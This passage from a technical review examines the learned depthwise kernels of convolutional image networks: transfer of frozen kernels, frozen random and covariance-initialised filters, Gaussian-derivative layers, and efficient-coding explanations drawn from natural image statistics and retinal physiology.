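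At first sight, the counts answer the question of how many spots have a real surround. The sharpening filter is the only one of the eight whose model has a ring of opposite sign, so about one kernel in seven would be centre-surround, and most of the kernels that the clustering labelled on-centre or off-centre would be blurs. The matching isn't precise enough for this conclusion, however. It uses mean-centred shapes, has no class for leftovers, and gives every kernel to the nearest filter however poor the fit. Here is where five simple 7×7 kernels would go, judging by the size of their cosines with the two idealised spot filters:

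| Kernel | Opposing weights around the centre? | Cosine with plain Gaussian | Cosine with sharpening filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (one central weight) | No | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma=1$ | No | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| DoG, widths 1 and 2 | Yes | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Thin line detector (−1, 2, −1) | Yes, on two sides | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Cross, $\sigma=0.6$ | No | 0.64 | 0.42 |

The two classes differ mainly in the width of the central spot, with single-pixel centres counted as sharpening filters and broader ones as Gaussians. The identity kernel counts as a sharpening filter, with a nearly perfect match, even though it has no surround, and the DoG counts as a plain Gaussian even though it has one. The crosses that fill most of this network's last layer also count as Gaussians. So the class shares, 63% Gaussian and 14% sharpening, don't measure how many kernels are blurs or how many have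 a surround.

The information that would separate them is in the offset. Write a kernel from the plain Gaussian class as $aT+c$, where $T$ sums to 1 and $c$ is the same for all 49 positions. If $S$ is the sum of the kernel's weights, then

$$c=\frac{S-a}{49}.$$

When $S=a$, the offset is zero and the kernel is a pure blur. When $a$ is positive and $S$ is smaller than $a$, the offset is negative and surrounds the spot with a flat field of opposite sign. At $S=0$, this field cancels the spot on a uniform area. When $a$ is negative, all the signs reverse and the kernel is off-centre. For the DoG in the table, $a=0.30$ and $S=0.15$, so the offset cancels half of the central spot's weight. The overwriting turns the DoG's ring into an even field of about −0.003 per pixel, which is still a surround but doesn't have the shape that Rodieck's formula describes.

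The same arithmetic undermines the names of the eight filters. The search centred all its candidates, so Filter 8 as printed sums to zero and has the signs of a balanced centre-surround kernel. It becomes a plain Gaussian only after one subtracts the background of −0.0386. Subtracting the background lowers the ratio $\rho$ of opposing weight to centre-sign weight from 1 to 0.03 for Filter 8, and from 1 to 0.46 for Filter 7. Filter 7 is therefore the better candidate for a real surround, but its ratio still depends on a constant that Lindeberg and colleagues chose to make the filter compact, not on the sums of the 915 kernels it represents.

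Perez and Yu, in *Normalize Filters! Classical Wisdom for Deep Vision*, split any filter into a difference and an average instead of giving it a yes-or-no label. If the filter's positive weights sum to $P$ and its negative weights to $-N$, with $P\ge N$, it equals $N$ times a balanced difference plus $P-N$ times a weighted average. Filter 7, with its background removed and its sum set to 1, has $P=1.84$ and $N=0.84$, so it is 0.84 parts centre-minus-surround and 1 part average. The average falls almost entirely on the central pixel, so the filter keeps the feature map and exaggerates its local differences. Perez and Yu also measured the ratio $(P-N)/(P+N)$ in three trained ResNets and found that it clusters towards 0, which means these networks' filters mostly take differences. ResNets use ordinary convolutions, so this result can't replace the missing measurement on ConvNeXt's depthwise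 kernels.

The learned filters in the frozen networks sum to zero, whereas the idealised versions of Filters 7 and 8, which together account for 77% of the kernels, sum to one. Yet the two networks differ by only 0.15 points. If the kernels were completely fixed, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny works about equally well whether its most common filter has a full flat surround or none, presumably because other channels and the residual connections can compensate. But *Quest* allows "learnable bias terms" during this training, and its derivation suggests that these are the offsets $b$ inside the kernels rather than the usual constants added to the output. In that case each network could have learned a suitable surround for its spots. The trained values of $b$ would show how often this happened, but neither paper reports them.

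## Whether networks need these shapes

ConvNeXt V2 Tiny loses only about a tenth of a point of accuracy when trained with eight frozen filters. The eight are therefore good enough, but other filters might be too. Testing whether a network needs spots and edges requires giving it other filters and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Babaiee's group mostly moved trained kernels from one network to another instead. Other researchers tried random kernels.

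### The Master Key Filters Hypothesis

Babaiee and colleagues proposed the Master Key Filters Hypothesis at the AAAI conference in 2025. They claim that some sets of filters work for visual data in general, and that depthwise kernels tend to converge to these sets whatever the dataset, task or architecture. The second claim is stronger, because many different sets might work equally well and training might end at any of them. The group also argues that kernels in the last layers are as general as those in the first.

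In each experiment, the group trained a network on source data, copied its depthwise kernels into a new network and froze them. They then trained all the new network's other weights from random values on the target data.

The first test repeats a well-known experiment from 2014, in which Jason Yosinski and colleagues divided the ImageNet classes into man-made and natural things. They copied the first layers of a network trained on one half into a network for the other half. Copying more than three layers lowered accuracy, and the loss grew with each further layer. Many researchers concluded that early layers are general and later ones increasingly specialised. Babaiee and colleagues used the same division with ConvNeXt Tiny, copying from man-made to natural:

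| Depthwise kernels in the network for natural things | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on natural things | 86.9 |
| Frozen, from the man-made half | 86.9 |
| The same, shuffled across layers | 86.2 |
| Frozen, from the first three layers only, repeated in all the others | 86.9 |

The first three layers of ConvNeXt Tiny have 288 kernels, so each kernel appears 23 times in the last of these runs. In the clustering, crosses replaced spots in the late layers of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. If the original ConvNeXt has the same trend, its accuracy doesn't depend on that trend. Shuffling reduced accuracy more than using early kernels everywhere did, perhaps because shuffling puts late kernels into early layers, but the difference is small and the group reports no repeat runs.

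### How both results can hold

In 2014, Yosinski's team froze whole layers of ordinary convolutions, which contain both the spatial kernels and the channel mixing. Babaiee's group froze only the depthwise kernels, which make up about 1% of ConvNeXt Tiny's 28 million weights. If layers specialise mainly through how they mix channels, accuracy should fall in the first experiment and stay level in the second, as was observed.

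Babaiee and colleagues go further and doubt that later layers specialise even in ordinary networks. When they froze all 49 convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 trained on man-made things, it kept 92.5% of its original accuracy on natural things. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less, about as much as the 2014 network. They argue that if specialisation increased with depth, the deeper and more accurate networks should transfer worse. They also froze ResNet-18 from the end backwards, and the result, by Yosinski's reasoning, would mean that the late layers are general and the early ones specialised.

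The reversed experiment is good evidence that the loss depends partly on how much of the network is frozen. The comparison of ResNets is less convincing because ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 pass 512 features to their final classifier, while the three deeper networks pass 2,048. A classifier trained on the new classes receives four times as many features in the deeper networks, which could explain their better transfer even if their layers were just as specialised.

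### Transfer between datasets

The group ran a wider test with ConvNeXt Femto, a small version with 12 blocks, on ImageNet and six other datasets. For a fair baseline, they also copied each network's own kernels into a fresh network, froze them and trained the rest for 300 epochs. The table gives the accuracy of this baseline and, for each other source, the difference from it in points. The sources run from the largest training set (ImageNet, 1.2 million images) to the smallest (Flowers, about 2,000).

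| Target | Own kernels (%) | ImageNet | Food | Sketch | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 87.3 | +0.3 | – | −1.2 | −3.7 | −5.5 | −9.1 | −8.2 |
| Sketch | 66.6 | +0.5 | 0.0 | – | −1.4 | −2.5 | −5.0 | −5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | – | −0.7 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| STL-10 | 82.7 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +1.9 | +2.5 | – | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Pets | 52.4 | +3.6 | +9.5 | +11.5 | +4.4 | +7.6 | – | −7.2 |
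| Flowers | 69.1 | +4.1 | +2.5 | +2.3 | +4.2 | +2.7 | −0.1 | – |

Kernels trained on a larger dataset nearly always did at least as well as kernels trained on the target dataset, even when the subjects had nothing in common. Kernels trained on photographs of food raised accuracy on the cat and dog breeds in the Pets dataset from 52.4% to 61.9%. Copying these kernels one layer at a time raised accuracy with each of the first eight or so layers, after which it stayed level. This is strong evidence against the idea that late depthwise kernels are specialised for food.

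The table gives less support to the claim about convergence. Kernels from Flowers scored 8.2 points lower on Food than Food's own kernels did, which wouldn't happen if every dataset led to the same kernels. The simplest explanation is that 2,000 photographs don't move the kernels far from their random starting values. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee and colleagues similarly found that a ConvMixer developed no clear shapes when trained on CIFAR-10 or on only ten ImageNet classes. The hypothesis therefore needs a condition about the amount and variety of data. Dataset size doesn't explain everything, though, since Pets gained more from the 5,000 training images of STL-10 than from ImageNet.

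Kernels also transfer between architectures. On Pets, ConvNeXt Femto reached 56.0% with kernels from an ImageNet-trained Femto, 67.0% with kernels from ConvNeXt Tiny and 66.5% with kernels from ConvNeXt Large. Kernels from three sizes of HorNet gave 58.8% to 63.3%. All these sources were trained on ImageNet, yet the results differ by up to 11 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks converge to one set of kernels. The test also leaves out the deep kernels of the larger networks, because the group copied each source's kernels in order from the first layer until Femto was full. Femto has room for 2,208 kernels, so it received kernels from only the first ten of ConvNeXt Tiny's 18 layers and the first seven of ConvNeXt Large's 36.

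In the last test, both the dataset and the architecture changed. Femto scored 55.5% on Pets with kernels from a HorNet Tiny trained on Food. That is 3.1 points higher than with kernels trained on Pets, but 6.4 points lower than with kernels from a Femto trained on Food.

The group also tried the reverse, freezing the pointwise weights and training everything else. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6% on Food and from 66.0% to 57.0% on Flowers. Specialisation to a dataset can't explain the drop on Food, because the frozen weights came from a network trained on Food itself. A more likely cause is that pointwise weights fit particular kernels in particular channels. If a pointwise weight is tuned to an edge kernel in channel 12, the new network has to learn an edge kernel in exactly that channel. Babaiee and colleagues point to this kind of mutual dependence, which Yosinski's team had called fragile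 co-adaptation, and they don't claim to have shown specialisation.

### Frozen random filters

A network that works well with copied kernels might work well with any kernels, so the transfer tests need a comparison with frozen random ones. Babaiee and colleagues report no such comparison. In *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023), Gavrikov and Keuper had already tested frozen random kernels in other networks. They left every spatial kernel at its random starting values and trained the rest of the network, including the pointwise convolutions.

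On ImageNet, ResNet-50, MobileNet and several related networks scored 3.21 to 8.19 points below their fully trained versions, while ResNet-18 scored 35.34 points below. On the small CIFAR-10 images, the gap was 1.6 to 1.9 points for networks like ResNet-50 and at least 16 for those like ResNet-18. The main difference between the two kinds is that only ResNet-50's blocks have a pointwise convolution after the spatial one.

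The pointwise step can build a useful filter out of useless ones. Take three kernels in one dimension, $K_1=(1,1,0)$, $K_2=(0,1,1)$ and $K_3=(1,0,1)$. None has a negative weight, and none is a spot with a surround. If all three act on the same map, a pointwise step can compute

$$K_1+K_2-2K_3=(-1,2,-1),$$

which has a positive centre and a negative surround. Any three kernels of this length will do, provided none is a combination of the other two. In two dimensions, $k^2$ such kernels can produce every possible $k\times k$ kernel.

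An ordinary convolution applies many kernels to each input channel, so their outputs can be combined to reproduce the effect of other kernels. A depthwise convolution applies only one kernel to each channel, so this works only if several channels carry the same map, or nearly the same one. MobileNet can produce these copies because its blocks begin with a pointwise convolution that increases the number of channels. Constructing an arbitrary kernel exactly would require nine copies of a map for 3×3 kernels and 49 for 7×7.

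Normalisation and nonlinear steps in real networks disturb these sums. For a cleaner test, Gavrikov and Keuper replaced each spatial convolution in a version of ResNet-18 with a larger one followed directly by a pointwise step. The expansion factor in the table is the number of spatial filters per output channel. The accuracies are for ImageNet, from one run each.

| Expansion factor | Random filters, frozen (%) | Trained filters (%) |
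|---|---|---|
| No pointwise step | 37.85 | 72.60 |
| 1 | 61.28 | 71.82 |
| 8 | 71.30 | 71.88 |
| 64 | 72.46 | 71.94 |
| 128 | 72.31 | not run |

With 64 random filters per output channel, the frozen network nearly equalled the unmodified trained network. On CIFAR-10, a smaller network with a factor of 128 slightly surpassed it (91.89% accuracy against 91.60% over four runs). Adding the pointwise step while also training the filters made the network slightly worse than the original. Gavrikov and Keuper think frozen filters prevent overfitting by limiting the patterns a network can form.

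These results seriously weaken the argument from transfer. A network with enough channel mixing can do without trained kernels, so high accuracy with frozen kernels doesn't prove that the kernels are general. But the results don't prove that spatial shapes are irrelevant. With no nonlinear step between them, the random filters and the pointwise weights combine into a single convolution whose kernels change during training, so the network may still need spots and edges but store them in different weights.

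Random filters do worse than trained ones when a network is narrow or shallow, or has no pointwise step after the spatial one. In tests with kernels 5, 7 and 9 pixels wide, the gap grew with kernel size, although enough mixing still closed it. Gavrikov and Keuper found that large trained kernels vary mostly in the middle and hardly at all near the border, while mixtures of random kernels vary equally everywhere. They suspect this difference in distribution matters more than any specific pattern.

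### Random filters with the right statistics

ConvNeXt has large depthwise kernels, so using random ones should reduce its accuracy more than it reduces MobileNet's. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (Trockman, Willmott and Kolter, 2022) reports that after 50 epochs on ImageNet, ConvNeXt Tiny reached 75.99% with trained kernels and 64.17% with frozen random ones. The gap of nearly 12 points shows that the content of the depthwise kernels matters in this architecture.

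The team then tried a milder kind of randomness. In a standard random kernel, each weight is independent of the others. Trockman and colleagues drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution in which they are correlated, imitating the statistics of trained kernels. Position $p$ is measured from the middle of the kernel, and $Z(p)=\exp(-|p|^2/2s)$ is a bell curve whose width depends on $s$. Leaving aside what happens at the borders, the covariance between the weights at $p$ and $q$ is

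$$\Sigma(p,q)=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(Z(p)+Z(q)\bigr)\,Z(p-q)-Z(p)\,Z(q)\Bigr].$$

The factor $Z(p-q)$ gives neighbouring weights similar values, while $Z(p)$ and $Z(q)$ make weights near the edge small. The subtracted product makes weights on opposite sides of the centre tend to differ. In the team's ImageNet runs with ConvNeXt Tiny, $s$ rises from 0.15 in the first layer to 0.9 in the last. At 0.9, the central weight has a correlation of 0.36 with each direct neighbour, and its left and right neighbours have a correlation of −0.25. A filter drawn from this distribution typically looks like a smooth, slightly lopsided lump.

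The formula has no preference for an opposing surround. Setting $p=0$ gives the covariance of the central weight with any other weight, and this is $\tfrac12Z(q)^2$, which is never negative. (A final step turns the matrix into a valid covariance and can change these values somewhat, and single draws may have a surround by chance.) These are the results on ImageNet after 50 epochs, in per cent, with the same settings for $s$ throughout:

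| Network | Independent start, trained | Independent, frozen | Correlated start, trained | Correlated, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 75.99 | 64.17 | 77.11 | 75.21 |
| ConvNeXt Atto | 69.96 | 51.43 | 68.06 | 64.43 |
| ConvMixer, 1,024 channels, 32 layers | 72.18 | 64.94 | 74.95 | 73.12 |
| ConvMixer, 512 channels, 12 layers | 67.03 | 60.47 | 67.34 | 64.12 |

In ConvNeXt Tiny, frozen random kernels lose 12 points, and adding the correlations recovers 11 of them. In the 32-layer ConvMixer, frozen correlated kernels even outperform kernels trained from an independent initialization. Training the correlated kernels instead of freezing them still adds about two points in both networks.

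In a shorter experiment, Trockman and colleagues trained the 12-layer ConvMixer for ten epochs with frozen kernels from three sources. Independent random kernels gave 47.4% accuracy. Kernels drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of each layer of a trained network gave 53.4%, and the trained network's own kernels gave 54.4%. So six of the seven points came from the means and covariances, and one came from everything else about the trained kernels, including any division into separate types such as spots and edges. A Gaussian distribution can't reproduce such a division, because its draws blend the types. Ten epochs is very short and this is one network, but no other experiment separates these two contributions so well. The result suggests that a network mostly needs kernels that are smooth and concentrated in the middle.

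Trockman's team also provides independent support for part of the Master Key Filters Hypothesis. Initialising a 256-channel ConvMixer with kernel covariances from a 32-channel version worked better than using covariances from a 256-channel network. Covariances also transferred between networks of different depth, patch size and kernel size, and nearly always worked better than independent weights. These tests transferred the statistics of the kernels without copying any individual kernel.

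### Starting from difference-of-Gaussians kernels

If trained kernels end up as spots, initialising them as spots might leave less to learn. In *Neural Echos*, Babaiee and colleagues initialised the depthwise layers with DoG kernels, half of them on-centre and half off-centre. They scaled each kernel so that its positive weights sum to 0.5 and its negative weights to −0.5, which gives it a full opposing surround. They varied the ratio of the centre's radius to the surround's randomly between 0 and 0.5. They compared this with Kaiming initialisation, the usual method of drawing independent random weights.

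| Network | DoG start (%) | Kaiming start (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer, 512 channels, 9×9 kernels | 66.34 | 64.00 | 2.34 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, 7×7 kernels | 76.74 | 76.17 | 0.57 |
| HorNet Tiny, 7×7 kernels | 76.40 | 76.06 | 0.34 |

On CIFAR-10, the method brought little or no improvement. With ConvMixer, allowing wider centres lowered the result to 65.20%, and using only on-centre kernels lowered it to 64.78%. A kernel's sign can matter in ConvMixer because a nonlinear step directly follows the depthwise convolution, so the next pointwise step can't simply reverse the sign.

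The gains don't show that the surround is useful, because a start without one can evidently produce a gain of this kind too. Trockman's correlated start, which has no built-in surround, raised ConvNeXt Tiny by 1.1 points over 50 epochs, compared with 0.6 for the DoG start, though the two groups used different training recipes, so the exact sizes aren't comparable. With 150 epochs, the gain from Trockman's start was only 0.07 points, so a good start seems to save training time more than it improves the final network.

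In *Unveiling the Unseen*, the group repeated the experiment with a ConvMixer of 768 channels and 32 layers. They initialized 45% of the kernels as on-centre spots, 10% as off-centre spots, 15% as crosses, 20% as first derivatives and the rest as second derivatives. After 50 epochs, this network reached 69.01% accuracy, and 96.03% of its kernels matched a known shape. With a Kaiming start, accuracy was 66.35% and 56.65% of the kernels matched. The group notes that it ran this experiment only once and without tuning. It also lists the same 56.65% for the published ConvMixer of the same width and depth, which reaches 80.1% accuracy. Two separate training runs are unlikely to agree to two decimals, so the figure may come from the published network rather than the 50-epoch run.

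The 96% is weak evidence that training favours these shapes. Babaiee and colleagues note that the kernels seem to have changed little during training, and a kernel that barely changes will keep whatever shape it starts with. Frozen kernels would have scored nearly 100%. Networks trained from Kaiming initialisation provide better evidence, because the shapes appear in them without being built in at the start.

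One way to test whether training actively maintains spots would be to start with filters that are equally smooth but wrong, such as spots in a corner of the kernel, and see whether the spots move to the middle. Another would be to start with far more on-centre than off-centre spots, as in this run, and check whether the proportions become more even, as they are in trained ConvNeXt V2 networks. The group gives no numbers for the final proportions in this run, and nobody seems to have tried the misplaced spots.

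### Building the shapes into the network

In *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021) added fixed DoG kernels alongside a network's trainable ones. According to the group's later summary, this improved performance, particularly when the lighting changed or the images were noisy.

Adding the same brightness to every pixel doesn't change the output of a difference-of-Gaussians filter whose weights sum to zero, although doubling the brightness doubles it. A real surround can therefore help with some changes in lighting in a way that a blur can't. The transfer and freezing experiments would not detect this benefit, because they measure accuracy on test images taken under much the same conditions as the training images.

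Other designers build kernels as weighted sums of Gaussian derivatives and train the weights. *Fully Trainable Gaussian Derivative Convolutional Layer* (Penaud-Polge, Velasco-Forero and Angulo, 2022) also trains the position, width, elongation and angle of each Gaussian. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, its four-layer network reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for ordinary 3×3 kernels. With only 1,000 training images, the figures were 80.5% and 78.8%. Each Gaussian basis had ten elements, compared with nine weights in a 3×3 kernel, and could cover a larger area, so the gain may have come from wider kernels rather than better shapes.

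Their test on microscope images of cell nuclei is fairer in this respect, because the ordinary network had 5×5 kernels. Restricting the kernels to sums of Gaussian derivatives lowered labelling accuracy only slightly, from 94.7% to 94.4%, and reduced the number of trainable parameters from 97,202 to 25,298.

The most recent networks of this kind are the residual ones of Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*. Each kernel is a weighted sum of Gaussian derivatives at one scale $\sigma$. Up to second order in two dimensions, and leaving out fixed factors, it is

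$$w=\sigma\,(C_1g_x+C_2g_y)+\sigma^2\,(C_3g_{xx}+C_4g_{xy}+C_5g_{yy}),$$

where $g$ is the Gaussian, the subscripts denote derivatives, and training sets the five coefficients. The sum can take many more shapes than a single derivative. Equal values of $C_3$ and $C_5$, with the others at zero, give a LoG and therefore a centre-surround kernel. Unequal values stretch it into a line detector. Adding some $g_x$ makes it lopsided, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ together give an edge at any angle.

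Every derivative of a Gaussian sums to zero, so $w$ can't be a blur. But the simplest block in these networks adds its input back, computing $f+w*f$ before the nonlinear step. If $w$ is a negative multiple of the LoG, the result is the input minus a multiple of the LoG, which is the sharpening model that Lindeberg and colleagues fitted to one of the eight master key filters. When Perzanowski and Lindeberg added the plain Gaussian to the sum in the higher layers, accuracy improved on a rescaled version of the STL-10 photographs. Blurs are also common in the late layers of ordinary depthwise networks, so the improvement is another hint that blurs are useful there.

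The design is meant to recognise objects at sizes absent from the training images. Changing the size of an image changes the response of a Gaussian derivative in a predictable way, so the network can apply the same coefficients at several values of $\sigma$ and compare the results. Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained at one size, tested at sizes spanning a factor of four, and report good accuracy over this range. An ordinary network is not guaranteed to generalise across sizes in this way. This gives designers a practical reason to choose Gaussian derivatives, but ordinary training on photographs of a fixed size does not directly favour them.

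### What a kernel's shape reveals

In the transfer experiments, Babaiee's group put the same depthwise kernels, trained on ImageNet and frozen, into six ConvNeXt Femto networks. One network learned to distinguish dishes, another hand-drawn sketches and a third breeds of cats and dogs. Because the kernels are identical, it is impossible to tell from them which network learned which task. The six networks differ only in their other weights, most of which are pointwise.

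The same is true of single channels. An on-centre kernel with a real surround marks isolated eyes if its input map responds to eyes, and small patches of grass if the map responds to grass. Interpreting the output therefore requires knowing what the input represents, which depends on the channel mixing in all the earlier layers.

A survey of kernel shapes can also miss filters that a random-filter network builds by combining kernels. In the example with three kernels, none of $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ resembles a spot with a surround, yet the network builds a centre-surround filter from them. Finding that filter requires combining the kernels with the pointwise weights that follow.

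Kernels on their own show how far beyond each position a block takes input, and whether it averages a channel, compares neighbouring values or passes the channel on unchanged. Distinguishing averaging from comparing requires the original weights, before mean-centring.

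## Natural image statistics as an explanation

Networks with frozen random kernels show that trained spot and edge filters are often unnecessary, but ordinary training keeps producing them. The training images may be the cause. Most of the networks discussed so far learned from photographs, which share a strong statistical regularity that neuroscientists have used since the 1980s to explain why retinal cells have surrounds.

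### The spectrum of photographs

In a photograph, a pixel usually has nearly the same brightness as its neighbour, and the similarity fades slowly with distance. Researchers describe this by writing the image as a sum of gratings, which are regular patterns of light and dark stripes. A grating's spatial frequency $f$ is its number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance, and its power is the square of its strength. In 1987 David Field measured natural scenes and found that power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so a grating with stripes half as wide is roughly half as strong.

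With this spectrum, every doubling of frequency contains the same total power, whatever the starting frequency:

$$\int_f^{2f}\frac{1}{k^2}\,2\pi k\,dk=2\pi\ln2.$$

Enlarging or shrinking a photograph therefore leaves this statistic unchanged. *The statistics of natural images* (Ruderman, 1994) calls scale invariance perhaps the most notable property of natural images. It could matter for convolutional networks, which process an image at several resolutions.

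### Subtracting a prediction

In 1982 Mandyam Srinivasan, Simon Laughlin and Andreas Dubs proposed that the surround of a retinal cell predicts the brightness at the centre from the signals of neighbouring receptors. The cell then transmits only the difference between the actual and predicted brightness. These differences are mostly small, so the cell can use its whole limited range of responses for fine detail.

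If neighbouring pixels in a row have a correlation of 0.9, pixels two apart $0.9^2$, and so on, the best linear prediction of a pixel from the two nearest on each side gives each direct neighbour a weight of about 0.50 and the outer two a weight of zero. Subtracting this prediction from the pixel is equivalent to applying the kernel (0, −0.50, 1, −0.50, 0), whose negative surround almost cancels its positive centre.

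Adding independent noise to every receptor, as strong as the signal itself, changes the kernel to (−0.17, −0.22, 1, −0.22, −0.17). Single neighbours are now unreliable, so the best prediction averages over more of them and gives them less weight in total (0.78, down from 0.99). Photons arrive at random moments, which makes dim images noisy, so the surround should become weaker and more diffuse in dim light. Srinivasan's team found this change in cells of the fly's eye.

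### Whitening and noise

In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) argue that the retina makes its output signals as independent of one another as noise permits, so that the brain doesn't receive the same information repeatedly. This idea is called efficient coding. If one considers only pairwise correlations, the goal becomes whitening, a linear transformation that makes the signals uncorrelated, with equal variance and a flat spectrum.

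Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, derives the filter. A filter's gain is the factor by which it multiplies the strength of a grating. In units of contrast, and leaving out the blur from the eye's own optics, the steps are:

1. Without noise, a filter with gain $K(f)$ changes the power at each frequency from $S(f)$ to $K^2S$. For a flat output, $K$ must be proportional to $1/\sqrt S$. With $S=1/f^2$, this gives a gain of $f$, which rises steadily with frequency.
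2. Photon noise has the same power $n^2$ at all frequencies, while the power of the image falls. At high frequencies, a rising gain would therefore amplify mostly noise. Atick puts a smoothing filter $M$ first and chooses it to keep as much information about the image as possible for a fixed output entropy. For a small penalty on entropy, the solution is $M^2=S/(S+n^2)$, apart from a constant factor.
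3. The smoothed signal, including its noise, has power $M^2(S+n^2)=S$. The nerve cells then add noise of their own, with power $n_0^2$. Whitening the total means dividing by $\sqrt{S+n_0^2}$.

The complete gain is

$$G(f)=\frac{M}{\sqrt{S+n_0^2}}=\frac{f}{\sqrt{(1+n^2f^2)(1+n_0^2f^2)}}.$$

The gain rises in proportion to $f$, peaks at $f=1/\sqrt{n\,n_0}$ and then falls, so the filter is band-pass, like a DoG. The gain at zero frequency equals the sum of the kernel's weights and is near zero, so the positive and negative weights nearly cancel. Because the gain falls at high frequencies, the centre has some width rather than being a single point. If the peaks of all the gratings that make up the kernel also line up at its middle, the positive weights collect there and the negative weights form a ring around them.

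Dimming the light a hundredfold raises $n$ tenfold and moves the peak to about a third of its former frequency. Real spectra also level off at very low frequencies, so lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh use $S=1/(f_0^2+f^2)$. With this spectrum, $G$ has no peak once $n\,n_0$ exceeds $1/f_0^2$. The gain then falls from zero frequency onwards, and the filter is essentially a blur. Efficient coding can therefore produce either a surround or a blur from the same images, depending only on the noise.

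Atick found that these predictions agree well with measurements of how much contrast people need to see gratings at different light levels. He calls this a prediction without free parameters, which is true of the changes between light levels, but he had to choose several constants for the whole set of curves. As the formula predicts, contrast sensitivity hardly depends on the light level for coarse gratings and grows with the square root of the light level for fine ones. However, the cells that lost their surround response under Kuffler's bright background changed in the opposite direction to the prediction.

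### How much the retina whitens

Direct recordings only partly support whitening. *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace* (2016) reports that the firing rates of ganglion cells are less correlated than the pixels of a naturalistic stimulus, but that significant correlations remain in the recordings.

A more demanding test is to change the statistics of the stimulus. In white noise, every pixel varies independently, so there are no correlations to remove and a whitening cell needs no surround. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) fitted receptive fields to the responses of 172 marmoset ganglion cells, once for white noise and once for natural movies. All four groups of cells had stronger surrounds with the movies, as efficient coding predicts.

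The team then filtered the movies with the fitted fields and measured how much flatter the spectrum became. Only the fields of the on-centre parasol cells flattened it noticeably. At the frequency where the effect was largest, these cells' white-noise fields removed 3% of the slope and their movie fields 10%. Artificial filters with similar centres, adjusted to whiten the movies, removed 88%. Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that efficient coding explains the adaptation only partly. Atick had warned that his formula describes the retina as a whole and needn't match single cells closely, but that can hardly account for such a large gap.

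### Why whitening doesn't determine the shape

Even a retina that whitened perfectly wouldn't need centre-surround cells. Whitening fixes how strongly the filters respond at each frequency but not how the gratings line up inside each filter. Two pixels with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 are enough to show this. Both of these pairs of filters whiten them:

| Solution | First filter | Second filter |
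|---|---|---|
| Principal components | (0.51, 0.51) | (2.24, −2.24) |
| Symmetric | (1.94, −1.22) | (−1.22, 1.94) |

The principal components are an average, with no opposing weight, and an edge detector. In the symmetric solution, each filter takes one pixel and subtracts part of the other, the two-pixel version of a centre with a surround. Rotating one pair by 45 degrees gives the other. In general, if a matrix of filters $W$ whitens data with covariance $C$, then $WCW^T$ is the identity matrix $I$, and for any rotation $U$

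$$(UW)\,C\,(UW)^T=U\,I\,U^T=I.$$

One therefore can't infer from uncorrelated outputs how many of the filters have a surround.

*Edges are the "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes*, by Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski, compares the two solutions for whole image patches. The principal components are typically gratings that span the whole patch. The symmetric solution, $W=C^{-1/2}$, consists of small centre-surround filters, one for each pixel. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (2009) adds a third set, a random rotation. Its basis functions, the patterns that combine to reconstruct an image, are band-pass but otherwise have no regular structure.

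Something besides whitening has to select the local, symmetric solution. One candidate is a limit on connections between cells. In a 2005 proposal by Benjamin Vincent and others, a limit on the number of synapses produces retinal receptive fields, and a limit on firing produces cortical ones. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) cite this proposal in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, but object that it is unclear why the retina and cortex should have different objectives.

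### Sparse coding and oriented filters

Photographs also contain structure that pairwise correlations miss, such as long edges. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this structure in 1996 with a method called sparse coding. They approximated each image patch $I$ as a sum of learned patterns $\phi_i$ with strengths $a_i$ and minimised

$$\sum_{x}\Bigl[I(x)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x)\Bigr]^2+\lambda\sum_i|a_i|,$$

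or the same expression with a similar penalty. The first term measures the error of the approximation. The second favours descriptions in which most strengths are close to zero, much as in the sparse autoencoders that Gorton trained on InceptionV1. The learned patterns were local, oriented and band-pass, like the fields of simple cells in the visual cortex.

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds similar filters by making their outputs as statistically independent as possible. It can do this by whitening the data and then looking for the best rotation. *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images* describes such a procedure for a related method. ICA can choose between rotations because natural images are not Gaussian. An edge filter, for example, barely responds to most patches and responds strongly to a few. If images were Gaussian, every rotation of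 the whitened data would be equally good. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The 'Independent Components' of natural scenes are edge filters*, found that the outputs of ICA filters are more sparsely distributed than those of principal components or symmetric whitening.

The contribution of filter orientation to efficient coding is less clear. *Natural Image Coding in V1* compared ICA with principal components and randomly rotated whitening, and found that the distinctive shapes of ICA filters gave no clear advantage in removing redundancy or in coding efficiency. Although the preference for edges is reproducible, its coding benefit may be small.

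Whether filters become centre-surround or oriented may depend on noise. In 2011 Yan Karklin and Eero Simoncelli trained a population of model neurons to transmit as much information about natural images as possible, with a penalty for firing. The filters became centre-surround when both the input and the output were noisy, and oriented, as in ICA, when there was no noise. This agrees with the first layers of ordinary image classifiers, which receive photographs with little noise and mostly learn oriented filters, although they aren't trained to transmit information.

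### On and off types

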